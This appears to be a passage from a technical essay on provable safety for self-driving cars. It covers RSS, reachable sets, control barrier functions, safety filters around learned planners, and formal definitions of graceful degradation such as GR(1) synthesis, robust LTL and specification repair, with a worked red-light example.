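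The manoeuvre has to avoid the collision and end at a safe distance from the other car. The ego vehicle plans it by assuming that the other car will keep its current acceleration, or keep braking until it stops. This assumption replaces the one that failed, and it may fail too.

A manoeuvre is legal only if the ego vehicle brakes no harder than B, the limit the car behind relies on, and keeps its sideways acceleration within a set maximum. When the manoeuvre begins, it must also be consistent with the proper response to every other road user, so the ego vehicle may not avoid one crash by swerving into the path of a cyclist. In the car-following example, the ego vehicle needs to brake at 5.2 m/s², which is more than its guaranteed 4 m/s² but within the limit of 8 m/s².

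This extra duty is the only one the ego vehicle has when the van runs a red light. Under RSS, a green light gives the ego vehicle priority over traffic on the crossing road, so the van must brake and the basic response allows the ego vehicle to drive normally.

Suppose both vehicles approach the crossing point at 15 m/s from the same distance, with the same response time, acceleration and braking values as before. The van needs 39.75 metres to respond and stop, so the situation becomes dangerous when it is that far from the crossing point. It then has half a second to start braking. If it doesn't, its response becomes improper when it is 32.25 metres away. If the ego vehicle takes another half-second to react, it has 24.75 metres left and needs to brake at about 4.5 m/s². Braking that hard is legal, so RSS requires the ego vehicle to stop or find another way to avoid the van.

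A building on the corner could instead hide the van until one second before impact. RSS lets a car with priority assume that hidden cross traffic will approach slowly enough, so the ego vehicle did nothing wrong by arriving at 15 m/s. After reacting, it has 7.5 metres left and would need to brake at 15 m/s² to stop in time. Unless it can swerve, or slow down enough for the van to clear the junction, no legal manoeuvre avoids the collision and the extra duty lapses. Braking at 8 m/s² would still reduce the impact speed from 15 to about 10 m/s, but RSS doesn't require it.

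### Causing a crash and suffering one

This gap in the rules comes from what RSS is designed to guarantee. Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a crash if it failed to respond properly, and the theorem ensures that the ego vehicle is never responsible. But passengers also care about injuries, whoever is at fault.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a case in which nobody in the crash is clearly responsible. The ego vehicle follows a car at a safe distance, and that car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle. The ego vehicle may be unable to stop because it assumed, as it was entitled to, that the car ahead was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front of it. The driver who swerved broke the rules but isn't part of the collision.

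The essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* defends the focus on responsibility on the grounds that we call people safe drivers when they drive defensively, even though someone else could still crash into them.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants a promise of no harm, but it doesn't justify ending the duty once a crash is unavoidable. A designer could add a rule that the ego vehicle must then brake at up to B, as long as this doesn't worsen the crash. The proof would still hold, because every car behind has already allowed for braking at B.

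### Choosing the numbers

The guarantee depends on values for ρ, a, b and B that no theorem determines. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for its open-source RSS software, describes the values as not yet defined and open for discussion or regulation. The ego vehicle cannot detect how good another car's brakes and tyres are, so B is always partly a guess. Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles aren't designed to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but some on public roads probably can.

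A very high B avoids the guess at the cost of longer gaps. If B is infinite, the ego vehicle treats every car ahead as if it were standing still, and the gap in the example grows from 40.4 to 65.4 metres. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes the case against this. If a car must allow for the best brakes on the road, then race cars determine its following distance all the time. Human drivers assume ordinary braking instead, and the paper wants the values to follow what each society expects of its drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them. (The standard IEEE 2846, which a later section covers, deals with such assumptions.)

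In practice, researchers sometimes choose the values to match existing habits. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) applies RSS to recordings of German highways. It sets the ego vehicle's braking to 6 m/s², which makes the required gap roughly match a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. At 100 km/h, the rule gives 50 metres and the RSS formula gives 48. Other drivers will accept a gap of this size. But a proof with such values shows only that the rule of thumb is safe if the braking assumptions are true, and the rule of thumb is not evidence that they are.

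Koopman and colleagues, whose research Intel funded, calculated how much the required gap between two cars varies with braking conditions. When both cars travel at 25 m/s and the response time is half a second, the gap ranges from 1.4 to 727 metres across braking values that cover everything from ice to sports tyres.

The required gap depends far more on the ego vehicle's grip than on how hard the car ahead brakes. If the ego vehicle can brake at no less than 0.6 g and the car ahead brakes at no more than 1 g, the gap is 40.5 metres. Removing the limit on the car ahead adds 32 metres. Keeping that limit but putting the ego vehicle on ice, where it can brake at only 0.05 g, adds 655 metres.

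A single worst-case value for all conditions would therefore make the car useless, and other road users wouldn't tolerate a gap of half a kilometre on a dry summer day. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small parts, called micro-ODDs. One might cover flat, dry highway and another hills with patches of ice. Each has its own range of values and its own proof. The vehicle switches between them as its estimate of the conditions changes, for instance when it approaches a bridge in near-freezing weather.

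This answers the objection about over-caution fairly well, but the uncertainty now lies in choosing the right micro-ODD. A proof for dry road doesn't apply if the road has just frozen. Koopman and colleagues also list events that can break the assumptions during a manoeuvre, such as a boulder that stops the car ahead, a sudden cargo spill, or brakes that fade as they overheat.

### Filtering a learned planner

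None of these rules refers to how a car chooses its path. According to *Vision Zero* (2019), a follow-up on RSS, the proper response doesn't depend on the underlying driving policy, so a car could even apply it on top of a human driver. Engineers can also apply it on top of a neural network whose behaviour they cannot verify.

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes such a design, called the simplex architecture. An advanced controller, here the learned planner, normally drives, while a much simpler controller can only carry out the proper response. A decision module continuously checks the RSS condition and switches to the simple controller when the condition fails. To avoid switching back and forth repeatedly, it returns control to the planner once the condition holds again with some margin. If the planner accelerates until the gap drops below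 the required 40.4 metres, the module switches to the simple controller, which brakes.

Other designs check the plan before the car acts on it. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a learned planner for real roads that chooses among candidate trajectories. A filter first predicts what other road users will do, using a fixed set of assumptions, and removes every candidate that fails its safety checks. The learned part then scores the rest.

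With either design, engineers no longer have to prove anything about the network, but they do have to prove that the filter is correct, that the brakes perform as it assumes, and that its information about the traffic is accurate enough. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* treats sensor reliability as largely a solved engineering problem. That is too optimistic for learned detectors, because testing alone can hardly show that their dangerous errors are rare enough.

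*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) states that if perception misses the car ahead, nobody can guarantee that the ego vehicle won't hit it. A filter that uses the same detector as the planner will miss the same car.

An experiment in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) shows why separate perception helps. In CARLA, a driving simulator, the researchers injected a fault that hid an obstacle in the ego vehicle's lane from the learned driving agent. On its own, the agent never replanned and crashed in every run. When the researchers added a safety layer that the fault did not affect, the layer braked conservatively. This answers the objection about perception only to the extent that the two layers fail independently. (Monitors that use learned perception themselves are a matter for a later section.)

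It is less clear how much a filter helps an ordinary learned planner. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) describes a system that refines a planner's trajectory and tests whether the vehicles' outlines would overlap. On 220 simulated routes with a planner called VAD, the number of collisions fell from 117 to 97. Collisions per kilometre fell more steeply, from 8.19 to 5.62, because the car also drove further.

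According to the paper, stalled cars can make a system look safer because they may never reach the dangerous part of the route. Stalling cannot explain the main result, since the total distance rose from about 14 to 17 kilometres. The overlap test seems to prevent collisions, because collisions on the first 36 routes rose from 10 to 17 without it. The improved system still crashed about once every 180 metres, which is very far from a guarantee of avoiding collisions.

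RSS can warn of danger early, but it gives little help in choosing the least harmful plan when all are unsafe. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) compares it with other ways of scoring danger. In one simulated crash, the RSS score peaked at 0.55 about 0.9 seconds before contact, while a score based on time to collision stayed at zero throughout. The RSS score also rose in a near miss, as expected, because RSS measures whether a distance is too short, which is true in both near misses and crashes.

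### Reachable sets

RSS protects the car with a fixed formula for each type of encounter. Reachability analysis instead computes where every vehicle could be over the next few seconds. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, use it to filter the decisions of a large language model. The model receives a description of the traffic and ranks three actions, such as "decelerate and stay in lane". The filter then works through these steps:

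1. It predicts the space that other vehicles may occupy at each moment.
2. It computes all the states that the ego vehicle can reach by carrying out the first action without entering that space.
3. If no states are left at some moment, it rejects the action and tries the next one.
4. If it rejects all three, the car carries out a fail-safe plan, such as braking to a standstill.

The computed set is slightly too large, so it can contain states even when no safe path exists. The full guarantee therefore relies on the fail-safe plan, which the system computes in parallel.

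Lin and colleagues tested two kinds of prediction on a simulated highway. One uses only the most likely path of each vehicle, while the other, set-based prediction, covers everything the vehicle could do within stated limits. They also compared the system with DiLu, another language-model driver, which has no such filter. Each range below covers three traffic settings, with 30 runs of six seconds in each:

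| System | Runs without a collision | Average distance | Share of time in fail-safe mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiLu | 53–93% | 95–117 m | None |
| Filter with most likely paths | 73–83% | 94–114 m | About 7% |
| Filter with set-based prediction | 100% | 86–114 m | 4–8% |
| Filter with set-based prediction and traffic rules | 100% | 70–86 m | 26–27% |

How well the filter works depends on its assumptions about other vehicles. When it assumed they would follow their most likely paths, it did worse than DiLu in the lightest traffic. Set-based prediction removed the collisions with little reduction in distance travelled. Requiring the ego vehicle to obey formal traffic rules as well led to much more emergency braking, partly because it was already too close to the car ahead at the start of most runs. Filtering took 0.03 seconds on average, while the language model GPT-4o took more than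 five seconds to answer, which is far too long for a junction.

Ninety short runs without a crash are weak evidence on their own, so the case for set-based prediction depends mainly on the proof. The simulated drivers also followed a standard car-following model, so the runs hardly tested reckless driving. Lin and colleagues limit their guarantee to behaviour consistent with the assumed traffic rules and vehicle models.

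*Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) explains how set-based prediction can use traffic rules. The software computes all the space that another car could reach, then removes the parts that car could reach only by breaking a rule. This leaves the ego vehicle more room to drive. But if "stop at red" is one of the rules, the prediction excludes the actual path of the van that runs the red light, so the guarantee doesn't cover the van. The software would have to restore that path as soon as the van failed to brake.

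*Safe and Non-Conservative Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving Handling Unanticipated Behaviors* (2024) presents a planner that allows for unexpected behaviour by other drivers, such as breaking traffic rules or exceeding the assumed physical limits. The planner still needs a bounded set of positions that the other vehicle might reach.

A planner must also be able to continue after another driver breaks a rule. If a driver cuts in illegally, the ego vehicle may be unable to keep a safe distance at first, and a planner that treats this distance as an absolute requirement will find no solution. *Real-Time Capable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving Using Reachable Sets* (2023) avoids this by penalizing short gaps heavily, so the planner can still choose the path that best restores the distance.

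### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits how fast a car may approach danger. Engineers choose a function h of the vehicle's state that is positive when the state is safe and zero at the boundary. The controller must then keep

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. For example, let h be the gap minus a margin of 5 metres, and let α(h) be half of h per second. With a gap of 25 metres, the gap may shrink by up to 10 m/s. At 7 metres it may shrink by only 1 m/s, and at 5 metres it may not shrink at all. A car that starts in a safe state and always meets this condition stays in a safe state.

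*PC-Diffuser* (Ku and Lyu, 2026) builds such a condition into a diffusion planner, a learned planner that starts with a random trajectory and removes the noise step by step. After each step, a filter adjusts the car's speed to meet the condition but leaves the steering as planned. The planner then continues from the corrected trajectory.

In simulation, the new version crashed in 10.3% of the 68 scenarios in which the original planner had crashed, while five other safety methods crashed in 74–89% of them. One of the five also used barrier functions but could change the steering, and in one scenario it swerved into the oncoming lane.

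The scenarios all came from the original planner's failures, so the drop from 100% exaggerates the general benefit. On the full benchmark, the driving score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.83 to 0.88, so the filter doesn't seem to improve safety by making the driving worse in other ways. However, it made the planner five times slower, producing only two plans a second. Correcting just the final trajectory took 1.5 times as long as the original planner, with crashes in 16.9% of the scenarios.

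Ku and Lyu attribute the remaining crashes to simulated cars that sometimes close in on the ego vehicle from all sides. Their proof would not cover these cases. It shows that a safe speed always exists, because the car can choose a speed of zero, but it ignores the distance the car needs to stop, which is the main part of the RSS formula. The calculation of dh/dt also includes only the ego vehicle's motion. In the experiments, the filter accounts for other vehicles through the planner's own forecasts of their paths, so if the planner wrongly predicts that the van will stop at red, the filter will use the wrong path too. Even if the ego vehicle stops in time, the van can drive into it.

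## How can graceful degradation be stated as a precise requirement?

The guarantees of RSS, reachable sets and barrier functions all have the form "if assumptions A hold, then guarantees G hold". This form requires nothing of the controller once A is false. A less obvious defect is that the controller can satisfy it by making A false itself.

Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises to win a match provided that none of the players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes. Their formal example is a controller that answers requests r with grants g:

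(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

This is linear temporal logic (LTL), in which G means "always", F "now or later" and X "in the next step". GF means "infinitely often", and ¬r W g means "no request until a grant arrives, if one ever does". The client is assumed to keep making requests forever, but never to repeat a request before it receives a grant. Under these assumptions, the controller must grant each request in the next step.

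A controller that never grants a request satisfies the formula, because the client then can't keep both assumptions. After its first request, the client either never asks again, which breaks the assumption that requests keep coming, or asks again, which breaks the assumption about repeats. The same problem could arise in a driving system if the ego vehicle is required to cross a junction provided that other vehicles eventually clear it. The ego vehicle could stop across their exit and satisfy the requirement without crossing.

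### Controllers computed from a specification

The request example comes from reactive synthesis, in which software computes a controller from a specification. The software treats the task as a game. At each step the environment makes a move, such as a request or a van entering the junction, and the controller replies. A specification is realisable if some controller satisfies it against every possible sequence of environment moves.

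Synthesising a controller from a full LTL specification can take time doubly exponential in the specification's length. Engineers therefore often use a fragment of LTL called GR(1) (Generalised Reactivity of rank 1). It allows three kinds of statement about the environment and the controller: how they start, what must hold at every step, and what must happen again and again. For a junction, the assumptions might be that cross traffic never enters on red and that the ego vehicle's light turns green again and again. The guarantees might be that the ego vehicle is never in the junction at the same time as cross traffic, and that it gets across again and again. According to *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019), software can solve the resulting game between environment and controller in time quadratic in the number of states and transitions.

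In GR(1) tools, "if A then G" usually has a stricter meaning than in ordinary logic. The controller must keep its step-by-step guarantees for as long as the environment has kept its step-by-step assumptions. This excludes the controller that never grants, because it breaks its own guarantee before the client breaks anything. But Bloem and colleagues show that this controller is allowed again if the guarantee is only to grant each request eventually, because it then doesn't break the guarantee at any particular step.

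*Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a forklift that sometimes stopped and never moved again. Its controller could make the environment violate the assumptions, one of which was that the forklift would eventually leave a station if it drove forward. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* reports that the tool slugs regularly produces controllers that violate the assumptions, and describes an algorithm that avoids this. The algorithm's controllers always leave the environment able to satisfy its assumptions, so if the environment satisfies them whenever it can, both A and G hold.

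That removes the coach's trick but doesn't help when a van runs a red light of its own accord. For such cases, Bloem and colleagues propose the goal "Don't be lazy": the controller should fulfil the guarantees as well as possible even when the assumptions fail. The definitions below are attempts to make "as well as possible" precise.

### Finitely many violations

The simplest definition concerns recovery. *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) defines a system as robust if finitely many violations of the assumptions cause only finitely many violations of the guarantees. An extended version of the synthesis tool RATSY computes controllers with this property.

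The motivating example is a controller that shares a resource between two clients. It must grant each request in the next step, and may never grant both clients access at once. The assumption is that the clients never make requests simultaneously. Ordinary synthesis can produce a controller that never grants another request after a single violation of this assumption. The robust version discards one of the two simultaneous requests, grants the other and then continues normally.

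To compute such a controller, the tool adds two flags to the game. The flag okₑ turns false whenever the environment breaks an assumption, and okₛ turns false whenever the system breaks a guarantee. The controller must then satisfy

GF ¬okₛ → GF ¬okₑ

in addition to the original specification. In words, the system may keep making errors forever only if the environment does too.

For driving, this definition requires the ego vehicle to drive on once the junction is clear, and it excludes a planner that never recovers from encountering a single van. However, it allows any finite number of errors, however severe, so a vehicle that collides with the van once can still meet it. It also sets no limit on how long recovery may take, so no finite recording of a drive can show that a vehicle has failed the requirement.

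Drivers will also keep running red lights for as long as there is traffic, and on an infinite run with infinitely many violations, the condition is true whatever the vehicle does. A controller can't easily exploit this, because it cannot detect whether the latest violation was the last, so it must keep trying to recover.

The time needed to compute the robust controllers rises quickly with the number of clients, as does their size. With ten clients, the resource controller grew from 1,072 to 90,215 lines of hardware code, and synthesis took almost an hour instead of less than a second. With fifteen clients, synthesis took more than seven hours and produced 6.2 million lines. In simulation, the controllers did better than the definition requires, usually recovering from an environment error after at most one error of their own.

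Ehlers and Topcu developed a related definition for GR(1) that limits how densely violations may occur. As Georgescu and colleagues' 2026 work (discussed below) summarises it, a (k, b)-resilient controller tolerates glitches lasting up to k steps if at least b glitch-free steps separate them. This suits violations during which the vehicle can still keep its original guarantee, such as when a van creeps over its stop line. It does not help when a van appears 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, because no controller can keep that guarantee by braking.

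### A fixed ratio between violations

To limit the damage, engineers can put a cost on each violation and require

cost of guarantee violations ≤ k × cost of assumption violations

for a fixed k. This comes closer to the ordinary meaning of "in proportion". It also implies recovery in the sense of RATSY if every guarantee violation costs at least some minimum amount, since a finite budget then pays for only finitely many of them.

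It is difficult to choose how to measure the severity of violations. For properties that must hold at every step, Bloem and colleagues' 2014 survey describes counting the steps in which they fail. At ten steps a second, a van that spends two seconds crossing on red violates the assumption for 20 steps. Counting steps is a poor measure of severity here. With k = 1, the ego vehicle may break its guarantee for up to 20 steps, which is enough to allow a collision, since a collision may take only one. Any k below 0.05 would prohibit the collision, but then no controller could meet the requirement when the van appears too late to avoid.

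Counting the steps at which a violation occurs fails altogether for properties of the form "this will eventually happen". A junction that hasn't cleared yet may still clear, so no single step shows a violation. Bloem and colleagues mention counting violated properties instead, but that treats a brief delay and a permanent blockage alike.

The ratio also describes only the worst case. If the van's worst possible behaviour makes a collision unavoidable, braking may not improve a controller's worst-case score. But the van's driver might still swerve or brake. The survey's goal "Never give up" covers this situation, and dominance is one way to formalise it. Strategy σ dominates σ′ if σ succeeds against every environment behaviour that σ′ succeeds against, and against at least one more. At the junction, a controller that brakes will often dominate one that carries on, because it also avoids the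 collision if the van takes half a second longer to clear the ego vehicle's path.

Synthesis with costs is harder than solving an ordinary GR(1) game because the software has to track accumulated costs as well as determine who wins. Standard algorithms for games with costs take longer as the cost values get larger, so finely graded costs slow them down.

### Grading the word "always"

A designer can avoid assigning penalties to violations by using a logic that distinguishes degrees of violation. Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, keep the formulas of LTL but replace its two truth values with five. They observe that "always p" can be true in only one way but false in several. For example, it is a smaller violation for p to fail once and then hold forever than for p to keep failing.

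The logic gives each endless run four bits, one for each of these statements, in order: p always holds, p always holds from some point on, p holds infinitely often, and p holds at least once. A bit is 1 if its statement is true and 0 if it is false. Each statement implies the next, so only five values are possible: 1111, 0111, 0011, 0001 and 0000.

An implication between two such values, a → b, is fully true if b is at least as high as a. Otherwise its value is b. Let p be "cross traffic obeys the red light" and q be "the ego vehicle stays clear of cross traffic". For "always p implies always q" to be fully true, the following must hold:

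| Value of "always p" | Behaviour of cross traffic | What the ego vehicle must achieve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1111 | Always obeys | Always stays clear |
| 0111 | Disobeys only finitely often | Fails to stay clear only finitely often |
| 0011 | Obeys and disobeys again and again | Stays clear again and again |
| 0001 | Obeys at some point but eventually never again | Stays clear at least once |
| 0000 | Never obeys | Nothing |

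The second row is RATSY's condition, and the other rows extend it to worse environments. When an implication is not fully true, its value still shows how much of the guarantee remains. For example, if cross traffic always obeys but the ego vehicle fails finitely often, the value is 0111.

The main advantage over ratios is that engineers can reuse existing LTL specifications without supplying any numbers. The disadvantage for driving is that the logic cannot express how large a violation is within a single step. A van half a metre over its line and a van crossing at full speed both make p false, and a gentle touch and a fatal crash both make q false. The third row is especially weak because in ordinary traffic, where some drivers obey and others don't, it requires only that the ego vehicle keeps returning to a state in which it isn't colliding with anything.

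Engineers should write a separate implication for each guarantee, with only the assumptions it depends on. A single implication from all the assumptions to all the guarantees keeps a weakness of ordinary implication: one van running a red light also excuses the vehicle for leaving the road finitely often. This happens because a conjunction takes the lowest value among its parts, so the logic, as Tabuada and Neider note, doesn't distinguish one broken assumption from several.

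The extra truth values increase the computation needed to check a system. For a formula with n subformulas, the software builds an automaton whose size grows as 5ⁿ, compared with 2ⁿ for ordinary LTL. With ten subformulas, that is about 9.8 million compared with 1,024. *Being correct is not enough* (Anevlavis, Philippe and colleagues, 2021) identifies a large class of formulas for which the growth is only 3ⁿ, which gives about 59,000 in the same example. Synthesis takes doubly exponential time in the length of the specification, as it does for ordinary LTL.

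### Weakening a specification after a violation

All these definitions keep the original specification and describe how far the system may fall short of it. An alternative is to rewrite the specification once traffic has disproved it. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, automate this. Their algorithm receives a GR(1) specification and a recording that violates its assumptions, then proceeds as follows:

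1. It finds the assumptions that the recording violates.
2. It weakens each of them until the recording is allowed. It can add a condition ("if no police are present, then ..."), add an exception, or replace "immediately" with "eventually".
3. It checks whether a controller can still meet all the original guarantees. If so, it leaves them alone.
4. If not, it computes how the environment could defeat every controller, and weakens the guarantees that fail. It repeats this until a controller exists.
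5. It discards any result that is weaker than another, and merges the rest where possible.

The baseline for comparison simply deletes the violated assumptions, then as few guarantees as necessary. Georgescu and colleagues tested both on five small specifications:

| Case | Observed violation | Guarantees after deletion | Guarantees after weakening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared bus | The bus is locked for one step | One lost | All kept |
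| Lift | Passengers press all three buttons | All kept | All kept |
| Traffic light, one road | A car stays put on green while police are present | One lost | All kept |
| Traffic light, two roads | Two waiting cars leave on red | All kept | All kept |
| Mine pump | High water and methane occur together | One lost, with a choice of two | All kept, according to the paper |

In the police case, the original assumption was that a car facing a green light is gone in the next step. The algorithm weakened this to apply only without police, and added that a car facing green eventually leaves even when police are present. The controller could then still guarantee that the road would keep clearing. Deleting the assumption entirely meant losing that guarantee.

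The red-light case is less impressive than it sounds, because the controller operates the traffic lights and its guarantees concern only those lights, for example that the two roads never have a green light at the same time. No guarantee covers collisions, so cars that leave on red cannot cause a guarantee to fail. As in the lift case, deleting the broken assumption was enough.

The paper counts all five cases as keeping every guarantee, but its listing for the mine pump shows a weakened guarantee. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The original assumption was that high water and methane never occur together. The repaired assumption is that they never occur together *while the pump is running*, and the methane guarantee now has an exception for the moment when both are present.

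This repair allows the coach's trick again. The controller sees both readings before it decides whether to run the pump. If both are high and it leaves the pump off, the environment can clear both in the next step. The water guarantee then requires the pump to be on, the methane guarantee requires it to be off, and the exception no longer applies. The controller can win only by starting the pump in the methane, which makes the repaired assumption false and ends all its obligations. The repair is therefore realisable, but it would be dangerous in a real mine.

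So the algorithm kept all guarantees in four of five cases, and in two of those four deletion did as well. The paper also discusses a better repair for the pump, written by hand: run it when the water is high *and there is no methane*. To choose this, someone has to know that an explosion is worse than a flood, which the formulas don't express. (The next section covers such priorities among traffic rules.)

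Georgescu and colleagues prefer the strongest assumptions that fit the recording, because they consider one observation weak evidence for a much looser model. Weakening the assumptions too far in one direction can also force the system to give up guarantees when a different violation occurs later. For driving, I would lean towards weaker assumptions where human life is at stake. For example, after one van has crossed on red at 12 m/s, it would be unwise to keep assuming that no van will do so at 14 m/s.

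The algorithm is also too slow to use during operation, as Georgescu and colleagues concede. It examined more than 4,500 candidate specifications for the mine pump, which has only three variables. They suggest preparing repairs in advance for foreseeable violations, which would include red-light running.

### A requirement curve for the red-light runner

At a junction, the violation and the damage can both be measured physically, so engineers can state the permitted loss in metres and metres per second. Suppose the ego vehicle approaches on green at 15 m/s, takes 0.5 seconds to respond, and then brakes at 8 m/s². Let d be the ego vehicle's distance from the van's path when the van is in view and can no longer stop before entering the junction.

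The ego vehicle covers 7.5 metres before it brakes, and needs another 15² / 16 = 14.06 metres to stop. If d is at least 21.6 metres, it can stop in time, and the requirement is no collision. If d is smaller, the ego vehicle reaches the van's path at

v(d) = √(15² − 2 × 8 × (d − 7.5)) = √(345 − 16d)

For d = 15 metres, this gives √105, or about 10.2 m/s. For d = 10 metres, it gives √185, or about 13.6 m/s. At 7.5 metres or less, the ego vehicle arrives before it starts braking, so the limit is the full 15 m/s.

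The requirement is that if the van is still in the way, the ego vehicle's speed at impact must not exceed v(d). The limits for other conditions follow from the same calculation:

| Distance d | Approach at 15 m/s, dry road | Approach at 15 m/s, wet road (4 m/s²) | Approach at 10 m/s, dry road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 m | No collision | 9.2 m/s | No collision |
| 20 m | 5.0 m/s | 11.2 m/s | No collision |
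| 15 m | 10.2 m/s | 12.8 m/s | No collision |
| 10 m | 13.6 m/s | 14.3 m/s | 4.5 m/s |
| 5 m | 15.0 m/s | 15.0 m/s | 10.0 m/s |

This closes the gap in RSS, which imposes no duty to brake once a collision is unavoidable. It also fits the ratio definition with a suitable choice of costs. Let s be the missing distance, 21.56 − d. On the sloping part of the curve, the square of the impact speed equals 16s. If the cost of the van's violation is s and the cost of the impact is its speed squared, which is proportional to the ego vehicle's kinetic energy, then k = 16 m/s², twice the braking rate. Impact speed would not work as the cost, because the curve is so steep near 21.6 metres that no fixed k would cover the smallest shortfalls. A shortfall of only 0.56 metres already permits an impact at 3 m/s.

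Tabuada and Neider object to ratios because the designer must supply the costs. This objection therefore matters little at a junction, where distance, speed and energy are already measurable. It matters more for contradictory instructions. If a police officer signals the ego vehicle to stop although its light is green, the natural measure of loss is how far the vehicle overruns the stop line. If the officer signals when the vehicle is 15 metres from the line, it should stop no more than 6.6 metres beyond it. But a disagreement between the map and the cameras about which lane goes straight on has no obvious size.

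Testers must measure d from the moment the van is visible to a working sensor. If they start when the detector reports the van, slow detection shortens d and makes the limit more lenient. The half-second of latency must include perception, prediction, planning and brake response. At d = 15 metres, a system that takes 0.6 seconds hits the van at 11.4 m/s and fails, and one that takes a full second doesn't slow down before impact.

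The curve sets a higher limit when the ego vehicle approaches faster. At 20 m/s, the limit for d = 15 metres would be 17.9 m/s, so a vehicle could make the requirement easier to meet by speeding. The requirement therefore has to fix the approach speed for each junction. If a building hides cross traffic until 15 metres away, slowing from 15 to 12 m/s is enough to avoid the collision, because the ego vehicle then needs 6 metres to respond and 9 metres to brake to a stop. The curve shows the trade-off between safety and traffic flow, but not whether the vehicle should slow down at every blind green light.

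The figures above assume perfect braking after exactly half a second. A practical requirement needs a margin, which could come from calculating the limits with 7 m/s² for a car that can brake at 8 m/s². This raises the limit at 15 metres from 10.2 to 11.0 m/s.

The curve covers only the proportional part of graceful degradation. Engineers also need to specify a recovery time, such as driving on within five seconds of the junction clearing if the light is still green. This gives testers a deadline to check, which "finitely many" does not. Engineers also need to state the unaffected guarantees separately, so that the ego vehicle is not allowed to mount the pavement to meet its limit on impact speed.

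### From discrete controllers to learned components

Most of this theory concerns finite-state controllers with true-or-false inputs. Synthesis software can examine every state of such a controller, but not of a neural network that receives camera images. The definitions still carry over in part because, like the earlier limits on late braking, they describe the vehicle's behaviour rather than its software.

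In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) try to carry over more than the definitions. They place a shield around an agent that learns by trial and error. The shield is computed from a GR(1) specification and replaces any action the agent proposes that would violate it. A checker monitors for broken assumptions. When it finds one, the system pauses the agent, weakens the specification and computes a new shield.

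In tests on the mine pump and the Atari game Seaquest, agents with adaptive shields complied fully with the logical requirements and earned close to the best possible reward, while fixed controllers often earned much less. This is good evidence that a learned agent can work within a changing specification. However, full compliance is easier when the system is allowed to weaken the requirements.

A junction is harder in several ways. Someone has to translate each situation into true-or-false variables for the shield, which is simple for a methane alarm but requires learned perception for "van will not stop". Like any filter, the shield is only as good as the perception it relies on. There is also no time to pause the agent when a van is one second away, so developers would have to compute the alternative shields beforehand. Finally, the shield keeps the agent's goals reachable but doesn't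 force the agent to pursue them, so a car that waits at the junction forever could comply.

Another approach grades formulas with real numbers instead of using true-or-false variables. Tabuada and Neider cite work by Fainekos and Pappas on temporal logic for continuous signals. In such logics, the value of "the gap always exceeds 5 metres" is the smallest gap during the drive minus 5. For the red-light curve, the margin is v(d) minus the actual impact speed. A planner that hits the van at 9 m/s after seeing it at 15 metres has a margin of 1.2 m/s. Developers could also penalise a planner during training whenever its margin is negative.

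Requiring continuity of the network itself, so that a small change in its input causes only a proportionally small change in its output, might seem simpler. Tabuada and Neider mention similar definitions for ordinary programs, but point out that these apply to software that turns one input into one output, not to systems that interact with their surroundings over time. A single pass through a detector is software of the first kind, and continuity is a sensible protection there against sensor noise. It is less suitable for the van, because the difference between a van that will stop and one that won't may be a few pixels in one frame, and the ego vehicle should respond to that difference by braking hard.

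Worst-case guarantees are the hardest part to transfer to a learned planner. A synthesised controller meets its specification for every allowed behaviour of the environment, but a learned planner may brake in time for a thousand vans and fail to brake for the next. The requirement for a learned system must therefore set a limit on the probability of exceeding v(d) in each range of distances. That limit should be strictest at 21.6 metres and beyond, where the ego vehicle could have avoided the collision. Testers must also check each range separately, so that good results at 10 metres cannot offset avoidable crashes at 25 metres.

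## Which traffic rules should give way when not all can be kept?

The automatic repair for the mine pump was dangerous because its formulas did not rank an explosion as worse than a flood. Traffic rules need a ranking too, since one road user's violation can make it impossible for others to keep every rule. *Reaching Safety at Scale May Involve Some “Rule Breaking”*, an article from Aptiv, a developer of automated driving, gives the example of a double-parked truck that forces a detour across solid lane markings.

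Suppose the truck is stopped on a two-way street with a solid centre line, leaving 2.3 metres of the lane free for an ego vehicle 1.9 metres wide. The ego vehicle can wait behind the truck, blocking the street until the truck's driver returns. It can squeeze past inside its lane with 40 centimetres to spare, although someone may step out from the truck. Or it can cross the line and pass at a comfortable distance. Even waiting may not be fully lawful, because the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), known as the Vienna Convention, requires road users to avoid behaviour likely to obstruct traffic.

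### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes a method for situations where a self-driving car can't keep every rule. The method was used on self-driving cars at nuTonomy, a company owned by Aptiv. Each rule is a function r that gives every possible outcome x a score r(x) ≥ 0, where zero means full compliance and a higher score means a worse violation.

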